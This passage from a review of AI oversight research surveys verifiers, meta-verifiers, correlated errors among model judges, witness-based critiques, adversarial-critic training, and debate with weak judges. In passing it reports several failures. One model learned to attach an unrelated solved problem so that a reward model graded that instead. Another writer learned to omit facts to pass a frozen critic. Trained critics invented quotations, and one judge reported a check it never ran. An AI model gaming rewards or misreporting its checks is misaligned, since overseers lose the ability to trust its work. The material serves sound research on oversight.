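About a quarter of GPT-5.5's correct rejections came with a wrong or incomplete critique. Across all the models tested, requiring a sound critique lowered the rejection rate for invalid proofs by an average of 12.3 points. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the best overall score, 65.1, which is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on valid and invalid proofs.

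GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs, and in 94 of those cases it had treated something minor, such as a conventional omission or a choice of notation, as a serious error.

Kong and colleagues also trained a verifier with rewards from their meta-verifier. On 94 held-out proofs, a verifier rewarded only for its verdicts rejected 67.3% of the invalid proofs, and one also rewarded for its reasons rejected 72.1%. In DeepSeekMath-V2, rewarding the quality of the analyses did not change the accuracy of the scores. The results may differ because Kong and colleagues' meta-verifier could penalize a verifier for missing an error listed in the expert's notes, whereas DeepSeek's could only penalize false claims. With so few test proofs, the difference might also be due to chance.

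Their final system runs the verifier eight times and accepts a proof only if all eight runs accept it, a rule taken from *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions*. The results show how far the runs are from independent:

| | One run | Eight runs | Eight runs if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid proofs rejected | 77.0% | 85.0% | over 99.9% |
| Valid proofs accepted | 81.4% | 79.4% | 19% |

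The last column is calculated from the first, assuming every proof is equally hard. If the runs had been independent, the rule would have rejected nearly every bad proof but also most of the good ones. In practice the runs usually gave the same verdict, right or wrong, so the extra seven runs changed little.

Changing what each run looks at can help more than repeating the same check. Nie and colleagues have a model look for errors in the whole proof, then in its halves and quarters, while keeping the full text in view. A second step checks every proposed error 16 times. They compared this with a vote among 16 judgments of the whole proof, allowing each method to reject at most 5% of valid proofs. With gpt-oss-120b on research-level proofs, the vote rejected 35.9% of the invalid ones and the search by parts rejected 58.0%. They chose the rejection cut-offs using the same proofs, so both figures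 may be somewhat optimistic. The search by parts also did better when both methods used the same amount of computation.

The checker can only confirm errors that the search has proposed, which limits what training the checker can achieve. On one of the collections, the untrained checker already confirmed nearly everything useful that the search had found, so training it brought no improvement.

Nie and colleagues' method found a mistake in a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory open for over fifty years. People had missed the mistake, as had twelve rounds of review by AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI. This is a single case, but it suggests that many reviews, even by models from different companies, can miss the same mistake.

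### Critiquing verifications without ground truth

Expert ratings and notes are expensive, so Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, tried to do without them. To train a process reward model, which judges each step of a solution, they had a verifier label the steps of about 64,000 solutions to mathematics problems. In one version, the verifier wrote a verification, critiqued it for missed errors and false objections, and merged the two into a revised verification. In others, it wrote 16 verifications, which were combined by voting on either the final verdict or each step.

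They trained a reward model on each set of labels and measured how well it found the first wrong step in solutions that experts had annotated. One kind of reward model gives only its judgments, and the other also explains them:

| How the verifier made the labels | F1, judgments only | F1, with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| One verification | 63.9 | 59.8 |
| One verification, with the correct final answer provided | 66.4 | 63.2 |
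| Vote on the verdict | 66.6 | 65.0 |
| Vote on the verdict, then critique and merge | 66.9 | 63.7 |
| Vote on each step | 67.5 | 65.7 |

Critiquing a single verification improved on the first row but did worse than the vote on each step. It also used three pieces of work instead of 16, so the comparison doesn't show that critiquing is a worse use of effort. But when Rahman and colleagues added a critique to the vote on the verdict, F1 rose by 0.3 points for one kind of reward model and fell by 1.3 for the other. The critique contributed little once voting had removed the verifier's occasional mistakes.

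Voting did better than giving the verifier the correct final answer. Rahman and colleagues explain that knowing the answer biased the verifier. It tended to accept faulty steps that led to the right answer and reject sound steps in solutions that reached a wrong one.

Voting can't correct shared errors, and training can make them more common. In another experiment, Rahman and colleagues rewarded a model whenever its answer matched the most common of its own 16 answers. Performance improved at first but collapsed after 150 training steps, when the model had learned to give the same wrong answer every time. The trained reward models were more stable but could also be exploited. Before the researchers added format rules, the model in training learned to attach an unrelated problem that it had already solved. The reward model judged that problem instead and gave full marks, while accuracy on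 the real task fell almost to zero.

### When another model family helps

A model trained by a different developer might notice what the first model misses. In DeepSeekMath-V2, the model that writes the final proofs also verifies them, and its verifier is closely related to its meta-verifier. *Verification Mirage* (2026) gives good reason to avoid this arrangement. It tested models on medical questions about images and hid who had written each answer. Every verifier was more likely to accept a wrong answer if it had produced the answer itself, even after the researchers adjusted for each verifier's leniency.

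*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 models on nine kinds of task. It measured how much more accurate a model's answers become if the model keeps trying until a verifier accepts one. Models gained least from verifying their own answers and most from verifiers in other families. Models that were better at the problems were also more likely to accept wrong answers from their own family. These were open models with at most 72 billion parameters, so the size of the effect may differ for current systems.

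But using different developers doesn't make errors independent. Researchers often summarise the overlap among $n$ judges as an effective number of independent ones,

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how one sentence relates to another, such as whether it follows or contradicts it. The correlation was 0.39, which makes nine judges worth about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, and people disagreed about many of these sentences, so some of the models' errors may be reasonable readings.

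The strongest models' errors may overlap even more. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three companies and averaged 92% accuracy, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Errors overlapped about as much among strong models from different companies as among Gemini models. The correlation between the errors of strong models and those of much weaker open-weight models was only 0.07.

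Weaker judges add independent information but also make more mistakes. Hossain and colleagues combined six strong models with five weak ones, which gave a panel equivalent to 3.8 independent judges. Its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

It is also hard to tell whether a second reviewer helps because it is different or because it is better. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), Song planted 150 errors in programs, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Two fresh reviews by Claude found 42.7% of them, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. If the two models' detections had been statistically independent, the mixed pair would have found about 64%. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 found only slightly fewer errors than the mixed pair, and the difference wasn't significant, so GPT-5.4 may simply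 have been the better reviewer. A program matched the reviews to the planted errors, and Song could not check the records of Claude's reviews against Claude's original output.

In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) found clearer evidence that a difference between models can itself help. They measured how low a probability a second model assigned to the first model's answer. On multiple-choice knowledge questions, this predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty, and the benefit didn't depend on how much more capable the second model was. On open-ended factual questions, though, a stronger second model helped more. All the models in these tests were small.

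Developers therefore have to use examples whose answers they trust to measure whether a new checker fails on different cases. Assuming that two models fail independently can overstate the gain from combining them by up to about seven percentage points, according to *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026). *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) warns that a check that looks redundant on average may still be valuable in a small group of cases where the other judges are divided.

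The value of a weaker model from a different family also depends on its role. In a vote, its mistakes count as much as its correct judgments. If it only proposes flaws for a meta-verifier to confirm, the meta-verifier can filter out most of its false claims, and a single real flaw that the other models missed can be enough to stop a bad proof. A second family therefore seems more useful for finding flaws than for voting, provided that the meta-verifier can recognise a real flaw that its own family tends to overlook.

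## Critiques that come with evidence a judge can check

It helps little to add reviewers who share a blind spot, or a level of review that is no easier than the one before. Both problems shrink if the critic has to supply evidence that leaves the next judge little to decide. Of the four critiques of the median function, only the one about [1,2,3,4] supplies such evidence.

### Witnesses and verdicts

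In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues want to compare models on mathematics that may be too hard for people to solve or fully check. They require each critique to include a witness, an object that proves there is an error and that a judge can verify by reading only a short excerpt of the answer. A witness could be a counterexample to a lemma, a failed test or a contradiction between two lines.

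Given a witness $w$ against answer $a$ to question $q$, a judge with a limited budget of effort $B$ returns one of three verdicts:

$$\text{Check}(w;q,a,B)\in\{\text{upheld},\ \text{rejected},\ \text{unresolved}\}$$

"Unresolved" covers claims the judge can't settle within the budget. Marro and colleagues require the judge to be sound, meaning it never upholds a false witness. An answer is critique-resilient, and counts as correct, if the judge upholds none of the critics' critiques.

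Critiques with checkable evidence are the best case for thinking that the regress ends. People can still make mistakes about a witness, so a second check may be worthwhile. But the second checker answers the same small question as the first, and people who answer it carefully should soon agree. The judge rejects the critique "Edge cases are handled badly" because it has no witness, without having to decide whether the function handles edge cases well.

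The rule also means that the judge never has to rate a claim of "no flaws", because the judge considers only claims that something specific is wrong. If a sound judge upholds a counterexample, the answer is wrong, but if no critic produces one, we know only that these critics didn't find one within this budget.

How much survival is worth depends on how often the critics would have found a flaw. Take again 100 answers of which 30 are bad, and suppose that the judge never makes a mistake about a witness:

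| Bad answers for which the critic finds a witness | Answers that survive | Share of survivors that are bad |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 76 | 8% |
| 20% | 94 | 26% |

With either critic, every rejected answer is bad. The weaker critic causes fewer rejections, but fewer rejections could also mean that fewer answers were bad. To find out which explanation is right, somebody has to test the critic on answers with known flaws.

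Critics in this scheme can also object that the question is ill-posed, which removes it from the comparison. They can also object that the answer is too obscure to check, for example because it uses an undefined symbol or asserts a major claim without justification. If the judge upholds an objection for obscurity, the answer fails even if its conclusion is true, so a model can't win by writing something that nobody can follow.

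### Eight models examine one another

To test the method, Marro and colleagues had each of eight models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, write and answer one question in each of 44 areas of mathematics. The other seven models then answered each of the 352 questions, producing 2,464 question-answer pairs. A question counted only if the answer from the model that wrote it survived critiques from every other model, which left 1,897 pairs.

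The model that wrote each question then critiqued the other models' answers. If it objected to an answer, the two models could debate for up to five turns each, and the remaining six models voted on whether the objection was right. When the six disagreed, people with a master's degree or doctorate in mathematics or computer science decided.

One answer called the Hilbert–Schmidt norm the "trace norm", which is a different measure of an operator's size. The critic pointed this out and the answering model conceded. A judge can check such an objection against a textbook definition without following the rest of the answer. Five of the six model judges upheld this one. GPT-3.5 voted to reject it, although it called the critique valid in its explanation, so a person had to decide.

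The final ranking of the models agreed fairly well with their scores in three mathematics competitions, with rank correlations between 0.82 and 0.85. The more important result for oversight is that weak judges produced nearly the same ranking as people. When each of the eight models in turn replaced the people as final judge, at most one pair of neighbours in the ranking of answerers swapped places. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, the order didn't change. Marro and colleagues conclude that a weak judge can reliably settle narrow disputes about the work of much stronger models.

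A stable ranking is limited evidence for this. In the main experiment, people ruled on only 61 claims, 44 of which were objections to other models' answers. The model judges had already upheld 566 such objections unanimously and rejected 10. The eight models also differ so much in ability that poor verdicts on the remaining claims might not have changed their order. Oversight depends on accuracy on single claims, because each verdict determines whether to accept a particular piece of work. Marro and colleagues report that every model, even the weakest, consistently agreed with the people. But the people could use language models to help them decide, so their verdicts weren't an independent standard.

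The narrow checks also took people about 90 hours. Even if that figure covers all 186 claims they ruled on, including those from preliminary experiments, each claim took almost half an hour on average. Many of these were hard cases on which the model judges had disagreed, but they show that checking a claim about one part of a proof can still take considerable work.

To measure how reliable the critics were, Marro and colleagues used a stronger model, GPT-5.4, in place of ground truth. It judged only 16% of GPT-3.5's answers correct but agreed with 95% of GPT-3.5's critiques. They conclude that catching errors is much easier than avoiding them.

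Their own figures suggest a narrower reading. Suppose that every critique in the sample is an objection and that a share $p$ of them are right. Precision is then $p$, recall is automatically 1, and

$$F_1=\frac{2p}{1+p}$$

For $p=0.953$ this gives 0.976, which is the F1 score reported for GPT-3.5, and the scores of the other seven models fit the formula almost as closely. The 95% therefore seems to be the share of GPT-3.5's objections that were right, leaving out every error GPT-3.5 missed.

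If two answers to the same question both survived critique but contradict each other, at least one must be wrong. GPT-5.4 found a contradiction in 160 of 3,779 pairs of surviving answers (4.23%). The rate was between 14.5% and 18.3% for pairs that included an answer by GPT-3.5, and at most 0.4% for pairs from the four strongest models. Marro and colleagues take this as a sign that fewer errors survive critique as models improve.

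That may be true, but 4.23% is not an error rate. Two models that make the same mistake don't contradict each other. Many of the questions asked for a proof of a given statement, and two faulty proofs of a true statement don't contradict each other either. Survival was often a weak test, too. Of the 1,226 answers counted as correct, 1,201 passed because the question's author, the only critic at this stage, raised no objection. The judges' instructions even allow an answer to survive with a recognised error. If the critic calls a proof circular when it actually leaves out a case, the judge has to reject the critique.

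### Training against a critic and a tool

For some tasks, a program or a reference work can check a critique, so no person or model has to judge it. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use such checks to train models in *RLAC*, short for reinforcement learning with an adversarial critic.

They start from tasks in which an answer has to pass a great many checks. Every fact in a biography should be true, and a program should work on every input. Nobody can list all the inputs, but an answer passes every check exactly when it passes the one it is most likely to fail. Let $R(s,a,c)$ be 1 if answer $a$ to prompt $s$ passes check $c$, and 0 otherwise. The writer and the critic then play against each other:

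$$\max_{\text{writer}}\ \min_{\text{critic}}\ \mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a,c)\big]$$

Each round of training has four steps:

1. The writer produces several answers to a prompt.
2. For each answer, the critic names one thing that is probably wrong, such as a doubtful fact or an input on which the program may fail.
3. An external validator tests that one claim.
4. Training favours answers that passed over answers that failed. It also favours critiques that exposed a real failure over those that didn't.

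In the first experiment, models wrote short biographies and the validator checked the disputed facts against Wikipedia. The researchers compared this with training on a general reward model and with a method that checks every fact. For eight-sentence biographies by Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the results were:

| Training | Correct facts | Wrong facts | Share correct | Checks used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
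| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 65.3% | – |
| Reward model | 23.3 | 8.9 | 72.3% | – |
| Check every fact | 25.1 | 3.8 | 86.7% | 438,949 |
| Check the fact the critic names | 24.3 | 3.0 | 88.9% | 76,800 |

The critic allowed slightly better results with less than a fifth of the checks. The gain was smaller on programming, where one model's average benchmark score rose from 55.1 to 56.6, compared with 55.9 for a method that ran far more tests. However, RLAC trained on only 2,000 problems, about 9% of those available.

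When Wu and colleagues replaced the validator's verdicts with random ones, the smaller Qwen3-4B was slightly less accurate after training than before. The method therefore needs a trustworthy check, even with an adversarial critic.

In the other variation they stopped training the critic. The share of correct facts was then 82.5%, slightly higher than the 81.7% with a trained critic, but the writer reached it by saying less. Its biographies contained 17.8 correct facts on average, compared with 21.6 with a trained critic and 19.6 before any training. The validator tests only what a biography states, so leaving out a doubtful fact is always safe. Once the writer has learned what a frozen critic looks for, passing that critic's review is also weaker evidence that the work is correct. On programming problems, the share of the frozen critic's tests that exposed a real bug fell from 42% to 34%,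 while the trained critic's share stayed above 39%.

The checks have faults, and a writer trained against a faulty test learns to satisfy that test. Wikipedia contains mistakes, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the tests in their programming data were noisy and incomplete.

### What a proof or a test settles

The most reliable check is a proof assistant such as Lean. Somebody writes definitions, a statement and a proof in a formal language, and the program checks that each step follows from fixed rules of logic. The result doesn't depend on how persuasively the proof is written or how long it is. Unlike a counterexample, such a proof can also show that an answer has no flaws of a given kind.

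Marro and colleagues object that if a model writes a formal proof too long for people to inspect, people have to trust the model they were trying to evaluate. But the proof assistant checks the steps, so people only need to read the statement, the definitions it relies on and any extra assumptions the proof makes. Their more serious objection is that a formal proof shows that an answer meets a specification, and the specification may be wrong.

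For example, a programmer might specify that a median function must return a member of the list, with at least half the members no larger than the result and at least half no smaller. A function can meet this specification, which sounds like a definition of the median, and still return 3 for [1,2,3,4] instead of 2.5, because three of the four numbers are no larger than 3 and two are no smaller. A proof assistant could correctly confirm that the function meets the specification for every non-empty list, even though it returns the wrong median for this one.

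A specification can also be so wrong that it requires nothing. If it covers only lists whose length is both odd and even, every function satisfies it, because no such lists exist. One safeguard is to ask for an example that meets its assumptions, which is again something small that anyone can check.

A failed test likewise shows only that the program's output differs from the expected output, and either could be wrong. If the person who wrote the tests also thought that the median of [1,2,3,4] was 3, the faulty function passes and a correct one fails. A passed test also shows only that the program gives the expected output for that input, whereas a proof covers every input.

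The doubt therefore moves from the answer to the specification, where it is usually easier to deal with. A specification is often much shorter than the work it describes, and many answers can share one. Critics can also attack a specification with witnesses. A judge can confirm the critique "This allows 3 for [1,2,3,4]" in a few seconds. But no tool can confirm that 3 is the wrong result, because that depends on what the person asking for the function wanted. The regress ends with that person's intention, which is a good place to stop if they are available and know what they want.

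Many tasks have no such specification. The plan for moving a hospital's patient records should work, cost a reasonable amount and not endanger anyone. A specification could include some precise rules, such as that every record in the old system must also appear in the new one, but writing down everything that matters would be about as hard as judging the plan.

### Claims that have no short witness

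This approach assumes that when an answer is wrong, there is usually evidence of the error that a judge can check. Marro and colleagues say that this holds only in some fields, and give subjective evaluation as an example of where it fails. It also fails for obfuscated arguments, because nobody can find the flawed step.

When a critic points out an omission, there is often no evidence a judge can check, because there is no excerpt to quote. Sometimes the critic can show the omission with a counterexample. For example, "It doesn't handle empty lists" becomes easy to check when the critic adds that the function crashes on `[]`.

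With forecasts, the evidence may not exist yet. A critic who says nurses won't use the new system may be right, but the judge has to decide before anybody has tried it. With value judgments, such as how much a flaw matters, there may never be evidence that settles the question.

Research proposals involve all of these difficulties, and somebody will have to judge such work if models do much of alignment research, as Leike hopes. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how well people and models judge proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 prompts. Ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, with four assigned to each prompt. They first scored alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

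Before the discussions, researchers from different pairs preferred the same one of two proposals 53% of the time, about what guessing would give. Afterwards, they agreed 49% of the time. Each discussion was a round of critiques of critiques, and overall the discussions didn't bring separate pairs closer together. Among judgments in which the researcher reported strong confidence, agreement rose from 59% before discussion to 68% after, but each of these figures comes from fewer than 80 comparisons.

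For their test, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence about both. This left 92 pairs. They estimate that other researchers would agree with the chosen labels 77% of the time. On the 50 pairs for which another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. Both figures overstate how well researchers agree in general, because the test kept only the clearest cases. They also measure agreement rather than accuracy, since nobody carried out the proposed research to see which projects were worthwhile.

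The best model in August 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the label 60% of the time. All the others scored within the range expected from guessing. Fable 5 did worse when both proposals were written for the same prompt. It matched the label on 69% of the 74 pairs from different prompts, which implies that it did so on only about a quarter of the 18 same-prompt pairs. The researchers and the models had the same instructions not to dwell on how well a proposal answered its prompt, but the models often judged by this anyway. Hiding the prompt improved their accuracy on same-prompt pairs by 17 percentage points.

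Models that are strong at other tasks aren't necessarily good at this kind of judgment. The models that scored near chance included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, though, differences between individual models may be due to luck. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with people, pointing to Fable 5's better results on pairs from different prompts.

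A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* doubted that people or models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers had 90 minutes to assess 15 proposals on their own, or six minutes per proposal, and then an hour to discuss them.

Whether an input makes a program fail doesn't depend on the judge's prompt, but without a witness like that, a verdict can depend heavily on how strict the judge tries to be. *SoundnessBench* (2026) compares models' verdicts on research proposals with those of experts. Llama 3.3 70B, now an old model, caught 5.4% of the unsound proposals with a standard prompt and 55.6% with an aggressive one. The aggressive prompt also reduced the share of sound proposals the model accepted from 100% to 74.4%.

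Even so, evidence could settle some disagreements about proposals. Baig and colleagues recorded the researchers' discussions and had a language model sort the causes of disagreement. In 17% of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal, which the other could correct by pointing to a line. In another 9%, one researcher didn't know of earlier work that the other could cite. But 23% of the disagreements came from different expectations, for example about whether a technique would generalise, and 21% from different views of how to weigh importance, novelty and the chance of success. An experiment might eventually settle the disagreements about expectations, but somebody would have to choose which proposal to fund before then.

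## Whether the judge makes the check, and how errors add up

Checkable evidence stops the regress only if the judge checks it correctly. Elasky and colleagues studied how often judges do this when they are weaker than the model whose work they judge.

### Five pairs of models

In each pair, the stronger model solved either programming contest problems or puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which involve working out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. The weaker model judged whether each solution was correct, and the researchers checked its verdicts against hidden tests and answer grids. In one version, the stronger model argued for its own solution. In the other, a second copy also acted as a critic and was free to agree or disagree.

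The researchers scored the judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions:

$$\text{macro-}F_1=\frac{F_1(\text{right solutions})+F_1(\text{wrong solutions})}{2}$$

The first $F_1$ is the harmonic mean of precision and recall for acceptances, and the second is the same mean for rejections. If 70 of 100 solutions are right, a judge that accepts all 100 is 70% accurate, but its two $F_1$ scores are 0.82 and 0, so its macro-F1 is 0.41.

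| Stronger model and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with a critic | Judge does its own check, no critic | Judge does its own check, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | programs | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | programs | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
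| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | programs | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The last two changes are small enough to be due to chance. In the first three pairs, the critic helped mainly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong solutions. Wrongly accepted solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points as a share of all verdicts, while wrongly rejected ones hardly changed.

Elasky and colleagues found two conditions that separated the pairs that benefited from a critic from those that didn't. First, the critic had to be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge was when it saw only the solution. In the two pairs that didn't benefit, the critic's macro-F1 was slightly below the judge's or less than a point above it. Second, the judge had to test the critic's claims instead of summarising them. The last two columns of the table give the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had worked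 something out for itself, for example by tracing the program on an input. The two judges that didn't benefit did this less once a critic was present. When they saw only the solution and the critic's first message, they did it in 16% and 25% of their correct verdicts.

Both conditions held in three pairs and failed in the other two, so the experiment can't show how much each matters by itself. In the successful pairs, the judges scored within three points of the critics, so a judge that copied every verdict from the critic would have done about as well. But copying is safe only if the critic is honest, and nobody had trained these critics to win. Testing claims should matter more with critics like the ones Kenton and colleagues trained, which learned to invent quotations.

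### A claim tested and a claim taken on trust

One of the programming problems asks for a tree with $n$ nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total $s$. A node's subtree size counts the node itself and all the nodes below it. The smallest possible total is $2n-1$, when every other node is a child of the root. The program ruled out only totals below $n$. Without a critic, the judge retraced the sample inputs and one trivial case, then accepted the program. In the debate, the critic argued that the minimum was $2n-1$. The judge derived this itself and tried $n=3$ and $s=3$. The program built a tree even though three nodes need a total of at least 5, so the judge rejected it.

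In another case, the program printed 4 for $n=0$, where the correct answer was 1. The critic named this input but wrongly claimed that the program would print 0. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, made a table of checks in which the program had a special case for $n=0$ and printed 1. The program had no such special case, but the judge dismissed the critique with 99% confidence.

The second critique gave a witness, $n=0$, and running the program once with that input would have confirmed the failure. But the judge only read the code and described a check it hadn't run. A person who sees the judge's table might reasonably believe the judge had tested the claim. Having a tool run the check is therefore safer than relying on a judge's report.

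Judges can also make mistakes while trying to check. In one case, the proposer and critic both correctly called a program right, but the Qwen3.5-35B judge overruled them because of a bug it had invented. It claimed that a line overwrote the last item of a list, when the line before it prevented that. The judge had instructions to trace an example and to distrust the model defending the program. Elasky and colleagues suspect that these instructions encouraged it to make up counterexamples. A simpler prompt raised this judge's score without a critic by about 8 points and cut the gain from adding a critic from 14.0 to 7.3 points. The same change made the gpt-oss judge worse.

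A stronger judge also gains less from a critic. When the researchers replaced Qwen3.5-35B with the 122B model as judge, the critic's benefit shrank from 14.0 to 3.3 points, because the larger model did much better than the smaller one without a critic and about the same with one.

In the three successful pairs, judges reached the same verdict with and without rebuttals in 94 to 99% of cases. In the weakest pair, rebuttals turned 104 rejections into acceptances and 28 acceptances into rejections, out of 988 verdicts, without improving macro-F1. A judge that has tested a critique itself has little need for a critique of that critique. Elasky and colleagues didn't study training, where a rebuttal did help Kenton and colleagues' weakened judge.

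In their post about the experiment, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal recommend measuring both conditions on a small set of labelled examples before using debate on a new kind of task. They also warn that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, and that programs and puzzles have clear right answers, unlike the research plans they ultimately want to judge. The checking rates come from one AI reviewer, Claude Opus, whose ratings no person has verified. The drop from 82% to 31% is probably too large to be a quirk of that reviewer, but the exact percentages are uncertain.

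### Agreement without checking

Several judges can agree without any of them having tested the claim. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), a full round of debate made unanimous verdicts much more common. Showing judges only the others' verdicts, without reasons, produced 91.5% of that increase, and asking each judge to reconsider with no information about the others produced 79.6%. Most of the convergence therefore didn't depend on the other judges, and their arguments added little. Unanimity after a discussion is poor evidence that anyone found the arguments convincing, let alone checked them.

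Zhang and colleagues report that a judge's acceptance was no longer a useful sign of correctness when the questions got harder. The judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 about its answers and could accept them, reject them or ask for more support. On graduate-level science questions, Haiku accepted 67% of Sonnet's correct first answers without revision, and 15% of the wrong ones. On the harder questions of Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 25% of the correct answers and 32% of the wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Haiku may have lacked the knowledge or tools to check difficult claims and challenged only the parts it partly understood.

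### What a series of checks can guarantee

In these experiments, the judge could accept an answer because the conversation sounded convincing. The protocol that Zhang and colleagues propose for human judges counts only the checks that the answer passes:

1. The claim and the records it refers to stay fixed throughout the review.
2. In each round, the judge chooses something to check, the model supplies the details, and the judge carries out the check.
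3. If a check fails, the judge rejects the claim.
4. Each passed check adds evidence, and the judge accepts the claim once the evidence reaches a threshold chosen in advance.
5. If the judge runs out of rounds first, the claim is rejected by default.

Their main example is a conference schedule that supposedly has no conflicts. The judge picks a requirement at random, for example that the speaker Lee can attend both her sessions, and compares the times. If one session runs from 10:00 to 10:30 and the other from 10:15 to 10:45, the schedule fails. The judge may also ask for explanations, but the answers don't count as evidence.

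Let $q$ be an upper limit on the chance that a false claim passes a check carried out correctly. Let $c$ be a lower limit on the chance that the judge carries out a check correctly. In the worst case, a false claim passes every check that the judge gets wrong, so its chance of passing a round is at most

$$\bar q = 1-c(1-q)$$

The evidence starts at 1, and each passed check multiplies it by $1/\bar q$. To keep the chance of accepting a false claim below $\delta$, the judge waits until the evidence reaches $1/\delta$, which is 20 for a 5% limit.

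Zhang and colleagues prove two bounds. One is that the judge accepts a false claim with probability at most $\delta$, whatever the model says and however it adapts to the questions. This holds because the evidence for a false claim can't grow on average, since it is multiplied by $1/\bar q$ with probability at most $\bar q$ and otherwise drops to zero. A quantity that starts at 1, never becomes negative and can't grow on average has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20.

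The second bound concerns true claims. Let $a$ be a lower limit on the chance that an honest model gives an adequate answer in a given round. If $n$ passed checks are enough to reach the threshold and the judge has time for all of them, a true claim is accepted with probability at least

$$(ac)^n$$

Neither bound requires the rounds to be independent, but the limits $q$, $c$ and $a$ must hold in every round, whatever happened earlier.

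### Twenty-nine checks

Suppose each check has a 1 in 10 chance of exposing a false claim. If the judge never makes a mistake, a false claim passes 29 checks with probability

$$0.9^{29}\approx 4.7\%$$

and 28 checks would not be quite enough to get below 5%. Now suppose that the judge wrongly fails a true claim in 1% of checks. The claim survives all 29 with probability

$$0.99^{29}\approx 75\%$$

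A judge who is right 99% of the time therefore rejects a quarter of true claims. The judge's mistakes can also let false claims through, so the bounds sometimes require more rounds:

| Checks the judge carries out correctly | Passed checks needed for the 5% limit | Guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 29 | 100% |
| 99% | 29 | 75% |
| 90% | 32 | 3% |

These figures assume that the model always answers adequately. If it fails in 1% of rounds and the judge also errs in 1%, the guarantee for a true claim falls to 56%.

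The judge can reject fewer true claims by repeating any failed check and rejecting the claim only if the check fails again. If the judge errs 1% of the time and the two attempts are independent, requiring 30 passed checks keeps the chance of accepting a false claim below 5%, and a true claim is accepted 99.7% of the time. Repeating the check is a small critique of a critique, much like the meta-verifier's job in DeepSeekMath-V2. It helps much less if the judge misunderstands the check in the same way both times.

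The same trade-off appears when models check proofs. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* describes one method that checks a proof as a whole and then in smaller parts, and rejects it as soon as any of up to seven checks finds an error. On 1,000 contest proofs, GPT-5-mini rejected about 66% of the wrong proofs with a single check and about 82% with this method. The share of correct proofs it accepted fell from 92% to 85%, though annotators had wrongly labelled some of the rejected proofs as correct.

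### Where the guarantee comes from

The calculation depends on knowing that each check has at least a 1 in 10 chance of exposing a false claim. The conference schedule guarantees some minimum chance because the judge can list every requirement and pick one at random. But if the list has 100 requirements and only one is violated, that chance is 1 in 100. If the judge carries out 90% of checks correctly, the protocol then needs 332 passed checks to reach the 5% limit, although checking every requirement once would take only 100. If only a fifth of the checks are random and the rest follow up on the conversation, the protocol needs 1,663 passed checks, because the follow-up questions have no guaranteed chance of finding anything.

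Random checks therefore save work only when a false claim would violate a substantial share of the requirements, which rules out obfuscated arguments.

Repeated reviews by a model offer no such guarantee either, because the model may miss the same flaw every time. According to *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025), if such a blind spot alone leaves more errors than the user can tolerate, the user needs new evidence from a source such as a tool, a formal check or a person with different expertise.

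### Many small checks or one large one

A judge could keep errors from adding up by checking the whole claim at once. But if that check is hard, one mistake is enough for the judge to accept a false claim. With several smaller checks, the judge accepts a false claim only if it passes all of them.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with the claim that two 20-by-20 matrices $A$ and $B$ multiply to give $C$. The judge can redo the whole multiplication, or use a shortcut called Freivalds' check. For the shortcut, the judge picks a random column $t$ of zeros and ones and tests whether

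$$A(Bt)=Ct$$

This takes far less arithmetic than multiplying the matrices, and if $C$ is wrong, the two sides differ at least half the time. The researchers compare one full multiplication with five such checks, giving the judge the same total effort for each method. They want to accept at most 5% of false claims and at least 90% of true ones:

| Method | False claims accepted, at most | True claims accepted, at least |
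|---|---|---|
| One full multiplication | 6.2% | 93.8% |
| Five random checks | 3.3% | 91.1% |

Five is the only number of checks that meets both targets. Four would let through too many false claims, and six or more would no longer guarantee that 90% of true claims pass.

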